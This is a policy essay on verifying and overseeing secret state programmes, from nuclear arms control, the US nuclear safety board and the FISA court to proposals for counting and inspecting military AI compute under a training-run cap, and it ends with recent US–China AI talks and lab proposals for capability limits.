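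New START expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep observing the treaty's ceilings, but Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. Talks had still not begun by late September, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release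 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

No treaty now limits the size of the American or Russian arsenal, and neither country inspects the other's missile bases. New START's ban on interfering with satellites has also lapsed, though the 1974 treaty on nuclear tests contains a narrower ban. Two agreements from 1988 and 1989 provide for advance notice of missile launches and major exercises. The United States was still sending these notices in 2023, according to the State Department (2023).

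### What the agreements needed

The successful inspections all dealt with objects that inspectors could count. Missiles are large, factories make them in known places, and a country needs many of them to change the military balance. On the biological visits, the teams had no such objects to count and had to judge explanations instead.

Rough parity also mattered. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but it left both with none of the types it banned. START I and New START set equal ceilings. When forces are unequal, the smaller power has less reason to join. China rejects three-way nuclear reductions with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Inspections would also reveal more to its rivals about a small force that depends partly on concealment.

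In 2022, missiles could still be counted and the two arsenals were roughly equal, but New START inspections ended because Russia's leaders no longer wanted them enough. Saying that an agreement needs willing leaders explains little without saying why they are willing. In the case of the INF Treaty, Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and remove the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes. Reagan wanted to eliminate the SS-20s aimed at his allies. Each needed the other's agreement to get what he wanted.

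Sceptics can argue from this history that verification follows better relations and does not cause them, so inspection is available mainly to rivals who need it least. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection for decades and accepted it only under a reforming leader, and the inspections ended when relations collapsed. Kelly himself says that the biological visits could not have happened earlier.

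They are largely right about how inspections begin. But in 1987 the two armies still faced each other across a divided Germany, and Steiner recalls some apprehension about letting the other side see such sensitive sites. The officers then gained practical experience, and one American official told The Moscow Times (2012) that a generation of officers on both sides had "learned to work together". People who ran the inspections have an interest in praising them, but the later record gives some independent support. The START I inspections drew on the INF ones, and New START inspections went on for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Notifications continued for a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

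## Oversight of secret work inside the state

A government can put its own security agencies under outside review without a rival's agreement, whereas American officers could inspect Russian missile bases only as long as Moscow agreed. The United States has imposed outside review on its nuclear weapons plants, hazardous waste at federal sites and wiretaps, each time after the agencies had policed themselves badly.

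### A safety board that can only advise

During the Cold War, the US government kept independent inspectors out of its nuclear weapons plants to avoid slowing production. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) says this seriously harmed workers, nearby communities and the environment. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led lawmakers to doubt whether the Energy Department could keep its own plants safe. The law describes the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of the plants, as quoted in Sosson's department presentation, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to offset that conflict of interest.

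The president appoints the board's five members, all experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party. About 110 staff oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, and five of the sites have resident inspectors. The board can't make rules or impose fines, but it must publish its recommendations and the secretary must answer them in writing. According to GAO, the board issued seven sets of recommendations in its first year, on matters such as operator training. In its most recent recommendation, from January 2024, the board found that Los Alamos National Laboratory had not analysed accidents such as a truck with radioactive cargo driving off a cliff.

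The law entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary for its work. The board does not oversee the safety of the weapons, but it may see weapons information that it needs to judge the safety of the plants. In 2018 the department issued an order claiming the right to decide what the board needed, and Congress responded by narrowing the secretary's power to refuse access.

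The dispute over access has returned. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) had no refusals of access to report to Congress. A year later, the Board (2026) listed eight and called its access problems the most significant in its history. It had been unable to complete a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas. A fault in these testers could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. Some of the refusals followed a memo of 10 March 2026, co-signed by Sosson, with instructions for field offices to withhold draft safety standards and pass doubtful requests up to headquarters.

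The memo is right that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board only advises and does not oversee weapons design, but the case for withholding drafts from the board is weak. As the board pointed out in April, Congress amended the law in 2020 to forbid the board to publish "deliberative process information". That ban would be pointless if the board had no right to receive such information.

By late 2026 the board was barely working. It had not had all five members since before the pandemic, and it lost its quorum of three in January 2025 (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). Since October 2025 Patricia Lee has been the only member. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum the board can no longer issue formal recommendations. In July 2026 it stopped publishing many of its routine site reports (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports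 on DOE ops*, 2026). *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) found in late November that the board still did not have full access to the Nevada nuclear site. The government has disabled its overseer without changing the law, because the president has not nominated enough members to restore the quorum.

### Fines for federal sites, and the Groom Lake exemption

Ohio sued the Energy Department in 1986 over pollution from a uranium plant at Fernald. In April 1992 the Supreme Court held that a state could not fine a federal agency for past violations of hazardous waste law, although it could fine a company for the same violations. Congress reversed that result in October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which exposed federal agencies to civil fines and let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issue orders to other departments. But the act gave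 the Energy Department a three-year grace period for waste that was also radioactive.

New Mexico has used this power against the nuclear weapons complex. In February 2014 a badly packed drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository. The state fined the Energy Department $54 million, and the department settled by funding more than $70 million in roads, water systems and other projects. State officials could show that Los Alamos had packed the drum badly without knowing how it designs warheads.

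A fine on a public agency moves money from one public account to another, so it probably hurts the agency less than it would a company, but it also comes with a public finding that managers have to explain. The power to fine also depends on states' willingness to confront the federal government. Raw Story's *Whistleblower sounds alarm as Trump moves to silence nuclear watchdogs* (2026) reports that New Mexico's top environmental official warned in June that the administration could curtail the state's oversight of federal sites, especially Los Alamos.

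The hazardous waste law lets the president exempt a federal site if doing so is in the "paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts at most one year. The president must report it to Congress and must make a new finding to renew it.

President Clinton used this power in 1995 for the air base near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51. Former workers and widows had sued, alleging that contractors burned toxic waste there in open pits. Clinton's determination exempts the base from waste rules only where they would require disclosing classified information (The White House, 1995). The exemption is about as narrow as one can be, but its narrowness did not help the workers. The EPA had inspected the base because of their lawsuits, but the results stayed secret, and the courts dismissed the cases to protect state secrets.

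The yearly renewals became routine. *Message to the Congress on the United States Air Force Operating Location* (Bush, 2003) notified Congress of one renewal, and Bush's determination of September 2003 repeats Clinton's caveats word for word. The president had to sign a renewal each year, but no one was required to reconsider the reasons for it.

A presidential determination can also grant a much broader exemption than Clinton's, which removed only the duty to disclose secrets. The White House's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (2026) exempts training flights in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from almost all water pollution requirements until April 2027. It uses a similar power under the Clean Water Act and, as at Groom Lake, came while a lawsuit was pending.

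### A court that usually hears one side

In the mid-1970s, Senate investigators found that American agencies had spied on citizens for decades without a judge's approval. The NSA had collected copies of international telegrams, and the FBI had bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978 and created a secret court to apply it. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government generally has to show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

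The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears the government's applications without the target or the target's lawyer present. By the end of 2012 it had turned down 11 of nearly 34,000. Critics called it a rubber stamp, but its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied that over three months in 2013 the judges had required substantial changes to about a quarter of the government's submissions. The refusal rate therefore understates the court's influence, but neither figure shows how the judges would have ruled if someone had argued against the government.

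In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The Patriot Act let the government demand business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had accepted that this covered the phone records of nearly everyone in the country, because a terrorist's contacts might be among them. The ruling was secret, so the public could read the statute without learning its official meaning. Two senators on the intelligence committee had warned since 2011 of a secret interpretation, but secrecy rules kept them from saying what it was.

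The phone records programme had many of the usual safeguards. Surveillance court judges signed the orders, each order expired after about 90 days, and the government briefed congressional committees. But nobody argued against the government's interpretation of the statute before those judges. When opponents could challenge it in open court, a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the statute did not authorise the programme. Congress ended the programme the next month. It also told the government to publish the surveillance court's significant opinions as far as secrecy allowed, and told that court to appoint outside advisers in important cases.

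These reforms have only partly worked. Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that the court still hears only the government in too many cases, and that a 2024 law limited the issues advisers may address and favoured former officials for the role. The court can also still disagree with public courts. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that the court has rejected the argument that officials need a warrant, or an exception to the warrant requirement, to search intercepted messages for Americans' communications. Two public courts have been more sympathetic to that argument.

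The court still operates, and its staffing is safer than the safety board's because the chief justice fills its 11 seats from sitting federal judges. But its legal basis is uncertain. Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without an order for each target, lapsed on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection may continue until the court's last yearly approval expires. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) cites three anonymous sources for that approval, which runs to March 2027. Two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to draft an executive order authorising surveillance after the lapse "if necessary". Such an order could let the president continue some of this surveillance without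 the court.

Oversight may nevertheless have changed the FBI's behaviour. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites FBI figures showing that searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law during that period. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) counters that a newly released court opinion shows the FBI still breaking the rules, so the lower number does not mean that all the remaining searches were lawful.

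### Dutch reviewers who can stop an operation

The Netherlands gave its overseers more power when it widened its intelligence services' authority to tap internet cables. Until 2018 a minister approved most operations, and a review committee could call them unlawful afterwards but could not stop them. A new three-member commission, with at least two former judges, now reviews ministers' approvals of the most intrusive methods before the services use them. If it finds an approval unlawful, the approval lapses. The older committee still inspects the services' files and systems and publishes reports with secret annexes. Both bodies were operating in 2025.

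The services complained that prior review was too slow for cyber operations, because hackers switch servers within hours and each new server could need a new approval. A temporary law therefore took effect in July 2024 for operations against states with offensive cyber programmes. It moved part of the review from before an operation to during it. The older committee gained the power to halt such operations, and ministers can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. One commission member, Bert Hubert, had resigned in 2022 because he thought the plan weakened oversight. The law did remove some prior checks, but a reviewer who can stop an operation in progress still has far more power than the American safety board.

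### What a reviewable exemption would contain

If the armed forces wanted an exemption from a law that makes developers register large training runs, drafters could borrow from these cases as follows:

- The defence secretary signs a finding for one named training run, stating which duty it is exempt from. All other duties still apply.
- The exemption ends after a year, or earlier if the model's purpose changes. A renewal needs new reasons.
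- Cleared reviewers from outside the department see the whole file, and one of them has the job of arguing against the exemption.
- Congressional committees receive a yearly count of exemptions with the reasons, plus a list of everything the reviewers asked for and did not get.
- The threshold for registration is public, and so is any official interpretation of it. The test results stay secret.

A signature and an expiry date are the easiest of these to get and do the least on their own, as the Groom Lake renewals show. The reviewers matter most, but a president who dislikes them can leave their seats empty. The 2020 law that strengthened the safety board's access also made the board easier to empty, because it stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended. An AI review body would be harder to empty if members stayed until their successors arrived, or if someone outside the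 executive appointed them.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven security regimes for American industries such as nuclear power and health care, and found that they worked less well when they were weak in any of institutional capacity, clear requirements, verification or enforcement. The paper applies this finding to private AI developers, but it fits the government's own sites too. The safety board never had enforcement powers and has now lost much of its capacity and its means of verification.

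### De Mooy's five questions

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) asks for similar features in the US government's unpublished framework for reviewing companies' frontier models. She accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that the tests should stay secret, but objects to keeping the criteria and the process secret as well.

| Question | De Mooy's proposal | Nearest precedent |
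|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Publish the types of capability, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides | Export controls that published bit lengths for encryption |
| How long can a review last? | A fixed maximum, then release unless the government invokes a specific legal power | The one-year limit on waste law exemptions |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria for the roughly 100 approved organisations | No close precedent among the bodies above |
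| How can a developer contest a decision? | Written reasons with narrow redactions, and appeal to another authority | Companies may challenge Section 702 directives before the surveillance court |
| What will the public learn? | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction | The published estimate of Section 702 targets, 349,823 in 2025 |

The encryption precedent shows that officials can publish a threshold without exposing the test behind it. For decades, companies could look up whether a product needed a licence while the government's methods of assessing it stayed classified. A threshold for AI is harder to set because no single number captures what a model can do. De Mooy therefore treats compute as a first screen, combined with tests of dangerous capabilities and checks on later changes to the model. A developer could still train a model to just below a published threshold,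 but after a few reviews it could do the same with a secret one.

Her questions concern companies' models, and some need changing for a model that the state builds itself. Release is a sensible default if the review of a company's product isn't finished in time, but when a military exemption expires, the ordinary rule should apply again by default. There would also be no outside developer to appeal, so the reviewers would need someone whose job is to argue against the agency.

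### Outside assessors for a secret benchmark

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the classified benchmark because the NSA director both helps to set the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, a civilian standards agency, would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

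This would be a quick way to get competent reviewers, but it protects much less against capture by the government than against capture by the companies. The centres depend on contracts from the agencies they would be checking, and the NSA sponsors one of the centres named in the proposal, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor in that position might readily report a technical error but hesitate to say that its sponsor's whole approach was wrong. Reporting its findings to Congress as well as to the agencies would help.

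### Speed, leaks and capture

Security agencies object that outside review takes time. The Federation of American Scientists agrees but considers the delay manageable. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can already approve an emergency wiretap and then apply to the court within seven days. The same approach could work for the urgent use of an AI model. Large training runs take weeks or months and need long preparation, so there is usually time to review them in advance.

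Each overseer given access to secret work is another person who could leak it. But Edward Snowden worked for an NSA contractor, not for an overseer, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has handled nuclear weapons information for more than three decades without a known major leak. Reviewers of an AI model could work on the agency's premises and computers, where they could test the model without being able to copy its weights. The remaining risk is small compared with the risk from the thousands of people who build and use such systems.

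Capture is harder to prevent. Judges who hear only from the government, year after year, may come to see cases as it does. Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can't read and criticise the decisions. Appointing an opposing advocate and publishing legal interpretations should help, but only if the government doesn't choose the advocate.

### Why a rival would not be reassured

Citizens may be satisfied if a judge they trust has seen the secret file, but a Chinese general has no reason to trust an American judge. An American official appointed the judge, who must also keep American secrets. If the judge found a hidden AI programme that broke an international promise, the law might forbid telling Beijing.

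Domestic overseers also check for different things than a rival would. The warrant that reformers want for Section 702 searches would protect only Americans, and foreigners would remain lawful targets. The safety board asks whether a plutonium plant endangers its workers and neighbours, not whether the country should be making more warheads. A similar board for military AI could find that a model was secure, well tested and lawful, but a rival would learn only that the model worked. Such reports can even alarm a rival. In July 2026 the safety board told Congress that refusals of access were coinciding with "a considerable increase in production" at the weapons plants.

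## Could verification reach a state's own AI programme?

A domestic safety board cannot reassure a rival state, which needs evidence it can gather or test for itself. A United Nations brief on frontier AI (2025) lists what such evidence might cover, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, and the size and speed of the computing resources involved. An outsider can check a limit on the size of training runs without knowing what a run is for. The main evidence for that limit is how many AI chips a state has and whether it used too many of them on one model.

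### What an outsider could observe

Chips are the best place to start verification, because very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and that ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could count new chips and follow each one to a declared data centre.

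Chips already sold are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched just 15 percent to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Using indictments and press investigations, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

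Chips in use also need electricity and cooling around the clock. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power at night than by day, so a load that stays constant stands out. Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. BC Hydro, in British Columbia, compared the power flowing through its lines with the power its meters recorded to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. At its peak the theft involved an estimated 4,000 sites, and the company cut it by more than 80 percent.

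This method is much weaker against a state, which may own the utility or be able to alter its records. Parshall is mainly concerned with private evaders and sets aside power generated off the grid, which armed forces can produce themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. At Parshall's rate of about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, 150 megawatts would run more than 90,000 H100s.

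Satellites can detect data centres without the state's cooperation, mostly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large chillers or cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones.

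A state could also try to hide a data centre underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a seabed site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Other states would be most likely to notice it during construction, because few yards can build the pressure vessels and anyone can track the ships that lay power cables.

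Records of computation show what declared chips have been doing. Inspectors can rerun part of a declared training run and compare the result with the operator's reported result. They can also read the electricity meter, since training a model and answering users' questions produce different patterns of power use.

Human sources, such as whistleblowers, spies and interviews, can reveal things that equipment does not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates them as highly feasible within a year. They are less dependable for a military programme, whose staff may face prison for talking. Defectors exposed parts of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, but only after those programmes had run for years.

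### How large a hidden programme could be

Estimates of which sites outsiders could find depend heavily on whether the state tries to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders could find most unconcealed sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that the chances drop sharply below that. If a state conceals its work, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their rough upper bound is the number of chips that nobody could trace to an owner, on the order of a million. They caution that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

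Parshall starts from the task instead and asks how many chips a covert developer would need to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Beyond a certain length of training run, a developer would do better to wait and use improved chips and methods. That length depends on the yearly growth rates of hardware value for money, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Under a strict treaty, with assumed growth of 6, 50 and 3 percent a year respectively, it is about two years.

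Roughly 20,000 H100s would draw 32 megawatts. An evader could try to hide that load behind the meter of a much larger factory. Parshall assumes the factory must use at least five times as much power as the chips. Only about fifty American industrial sites use that much, so inspectors could visit all of them.

The developer could instead divide the run among hundreds of small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers could use this method to keep each site below the size at which it must register. Parshall replies that small sites still use power. In many scenarios, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site if they made around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency makes.

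That number is reasonable for a government policing its own companies. But if the government's own programme is being checked, it would have to let foreign inspectors into tens of thousands of buildings every year, whereas New START allowed 18 inspections a year.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Inspectors have to find chips and also know what the declared ones do. The most detailed answer comes from *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by an Oxford-led group, Harack, Trager and colleagues. The group assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to govern that work too. It also assumes that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss, and that algorithms may improve quickly.

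A state would have to prove that its computations followed a rule without revealing them. The scheme works roughly like this:

1. Both sides inspect the hardware in a declared data centre and then monitor it, so that nobody can swap or rewire anything.
2. As the chips run, the system produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix the code and data in place without revealing them.
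3. The state later sends the real code and data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together.
4. Computers there check the material against the commitments. If the state has substituted a different model, the strings will not match.
5. The rival's own tests then run on the material. Only the results leave the building, such as a statement that the run stayed under the limit.

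The commitments could come from security features already present on some leading AI chips. But nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a Chinese inspector would have to trust that an American chip has no hidden function. Alternatively, new devices on the network cables could record commitments for all the traffic that passes through. These devices do not need the most advanced chips, so the two states could make them together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think such hardware might be ready after several months of focused effort, though they leave open how much the network scheme would cost and how long it would take at scale.

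They conclude that states cannot verify rules on data centre computations today but probably could after about five years of serious work. This is an optimistic forecast about a system nobody has built. The neutral data centre would hold material from both countries' most secret projects, giving each country's intelligence service a strong reason to break into it. The scheme also depends on knowing where the chips are, because it can check whether declared chips followed the rule but cannot find a hidden data centre.

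For armed forces, Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in containers. Inspectors would check and seal the monitoring equipment, and the army could then move the container to a secret location. The rival would know what the container held but not where to strike it. They also advise governments to build AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that a later inspection exposes less. An army that puts its chips next to a missile laboratory has a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out.

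### Why weapons are harder to check

Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. They rate verifiability for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists systems that armies already use, including the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target. The Lancet has been widely used in Ukraine and reportedly uses AI to choose what to hit. If a treaty required a person to approve each strike, an inspector could examine a Lancet and find that its software requires approval, but a soldier could load different software the next day. A device that reported every software change to the enemy would solve this, but no army would use one in battle.

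Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, but no equivalent test shows in advance whether an AI system will behave harmfully. This difficulty also applies to military models in data centres. A treaty could more reliably limit how much compute an army uses to train a model than what the model can do or how the army later uses it.

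### Koonin's case and the arguments against it

Koonin doubts that anyone can verify limits on AI development. He ranks technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons need large plants and rare materials. Biological weapons are harder to spot, but a company that makes DNA can notice a dangerous order, and a sudden vaccination campaign might reveal a state's programme. He puts AI last, writing that "a bedroom (or a bunker) can be a laboratory." The methods are public, anyone can rent chips, and people can copy a finished model in seconds.

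He adds that a treaty would restrain the wrong side, because outsiders could see whether an open society kept its promise, while a closed one could cheat unobserved. He would rather keep American companies at the frontier, require them to give the government confidential records of their tests, and invest in defences against attacks that use AI.

The supply chain for chips counts against this ranking. Belfield noted in 2024 that each type of nuclear equipment under international export guidelines has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A very large run would also be hard to pass off as weather forecasting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* observes that a company claiming to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations could arouse suspicion. Koonin is wrong to say that there is no facility to inspect, because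 nobody can train a 10²⁷ FLOP model in a bedroom.

He may turn out to be right later. If algorithms improve enough, a dangerous model will need fewer chips, and the sites will be too small for satellites to detect. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if this happened or if distributed training worked well. Koopmanschap and Barten, who favour controls, also expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the compute threshold falls. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many more years inspection will work.

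The Hoover Institution, where Koonin works, is divided. He notes that his colleague Niall Ferguson wants a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control, while a group that includes Philip Zelikow and Eric Schmidt prefers a joint defence effort by a coalition of countries. Koonin's point about lopsided compliance is also an argument against broad exemptions, because if a treaty excludes all defence work, outsiders cannot see what even an open society does in that area.

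### An illustrative cap with a defence exemption

All the figures for the two states in this example are invented. They agree that nobody may put more than 10²⁷ operations into a single training run. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, two proposals from 2025, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, would ban training above this level. Each state has a million AI chips, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The treaty exempts chips used for defence. If f is the exempt share, the time those chips need to reach the cap is

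t = 10²⁷ / (f × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

| Exempt chips | Time to reach the cap | Operations possible in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (2%) | About 4 years | 0.25 × 10²⁷ |
| 100,000 (10%) | 289 days | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 400,000 (40%) | 72 days | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,000,000 (100%) | 29 days | 12.6 × 10²⁷ |

If the treaty does not state how many chips the exemption covers, a state can assign all of them to defence and pass the cap in a month without breaking any rule, so its rival has to plan for that. With a declared ceiling of 2 percent of the state's chips, the exemption allows only a quarter of a training run at the cap each year. The rival then knows roughly how far the army's work could have gone, even if the work itself stays secret.

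Negotiators could set the ceiling by deciding how long the exempt chips should take to reach the cap. For at least a year, the ceiling would have to be just under 8 percent, and for two years, about 4 percent. Inspectors would then have to count the exempt chips and confirm that no other chips were used in the exempt run, but they would not need to know what the army was training.

The four years in the first row depend on how fast the chips are assumed to be. In Parshall's estimate, 20,000 H100s reach the same total in two years because the estimate implies nearly twice as many useful operations per chip. A ceiling should therefore limit computing capacity rather than the number of chips. Otherwise, an army could replace old chips with faster ones and stay within the ceiling.

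A percentage can also mislead. Epoch AI estimates that a US national AI project could gather the equivalent of about 27 million H100s. Two percent of that is the equivalent of 540,000 H100s, which would pass the cap in 54 days at the speed in this example. A fixed amount of capacity would be a more reliable measure as the total grows.

Better algorithms weaken any ceiling over time. Suppose they improve threefold a year, which Parshall's paper gives as the current rate. After one year, 20,000 chips could train a model as capable as the original 10²⁷ one in 16 months instead of four years, and after two years in little more than five months. If the treaty also slowed research, so that algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, the same chips would still need only about 21 months after two years. The parties would have to lower the ceiling regularly, and an army that had planned around its allowance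 would probably resist.

Undeclared chips do more damage at the start. If a state with 20,000 exempt chips also hides 100,000, the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out, it could reach the cap in eight months instead of four years. This assumes the state can make the two groups of chips work together. After a year of threefold progress, it could match the original model in 80 days.

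### Three ways to treat military compute

Negotiators could leave military compute out of an agreement, include it under special inspection rules, or treat it like any other.

| Treatment | Who supports it | What a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | EU governments, in the AI Act; the parties that negotiated the Council of Europe convention | Nothing inside the excluded work | A state can move any project into the excluded area |
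| Declaration with managed access | Harack and colleagues, in the most developed form | The number of declared chips and the results of agreed tests | Relies on unbuilt systems and on finding hidden chips |
| No exemption | Koopmanschap and Barten; MIRI's draft treaty comes close | All AI chips above a set amount | Leading military powers may refuse to join |

The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention were written with civilian products and human rights in mind, not arms control, so excluding national security work entirely does limited harm. The same exclusion in a cap on training runs would exempt some of the work that a rival fears most.

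Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement must control every place with enough chips to violate it, which includes military data centres. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, goes furthest in practice. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the cap in the example, and require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Rules this strict would be simple to explain to a rival because nobody would have to distinguish defence work from other work. But a government that believes AI will decide its next war is unlikely to accept them unless it fears AI itself even more.

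Harack and colleagues want the rules to apply to armies too, while the contents of the computation stay secret. A state might accept this more easily than a full inspection, and its rival would still get some evidence of compliance. A declared ceiling fits this approach well because a simple version could work before the neutral data centre exists. Inspectors could count chips and watch power meters, with managed access protecting everything else in the building.

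### Where the US–China talks stand

Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the two countries held their first AI dialogue shortly before President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American and Chinese texts side by side. They match closely, except that the Chinese text says "AI Dialogue", even though the White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

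If satellite images showed an unexplained military data centre, one government could use an incident channel to ask the other about it. But a government that was hiding something could lie, as Soviet officials did about Sverdlovsk.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish such guardrails and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened controls on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

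Bessent's version would go further than the agreement Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, which said only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would be very hard to check, because it concerns how soldiers use AI and sets no limit on what either state may train. Neither government has announced a cap on its training runs or invited the other to inspect a data centre.

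### The companies' proposals

AI companies have gone further than governments in discussing limits on the technology itself. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki wanted the industry to use perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

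A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan as an agreement among AI labs that would require safeguards before each increase in capability. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

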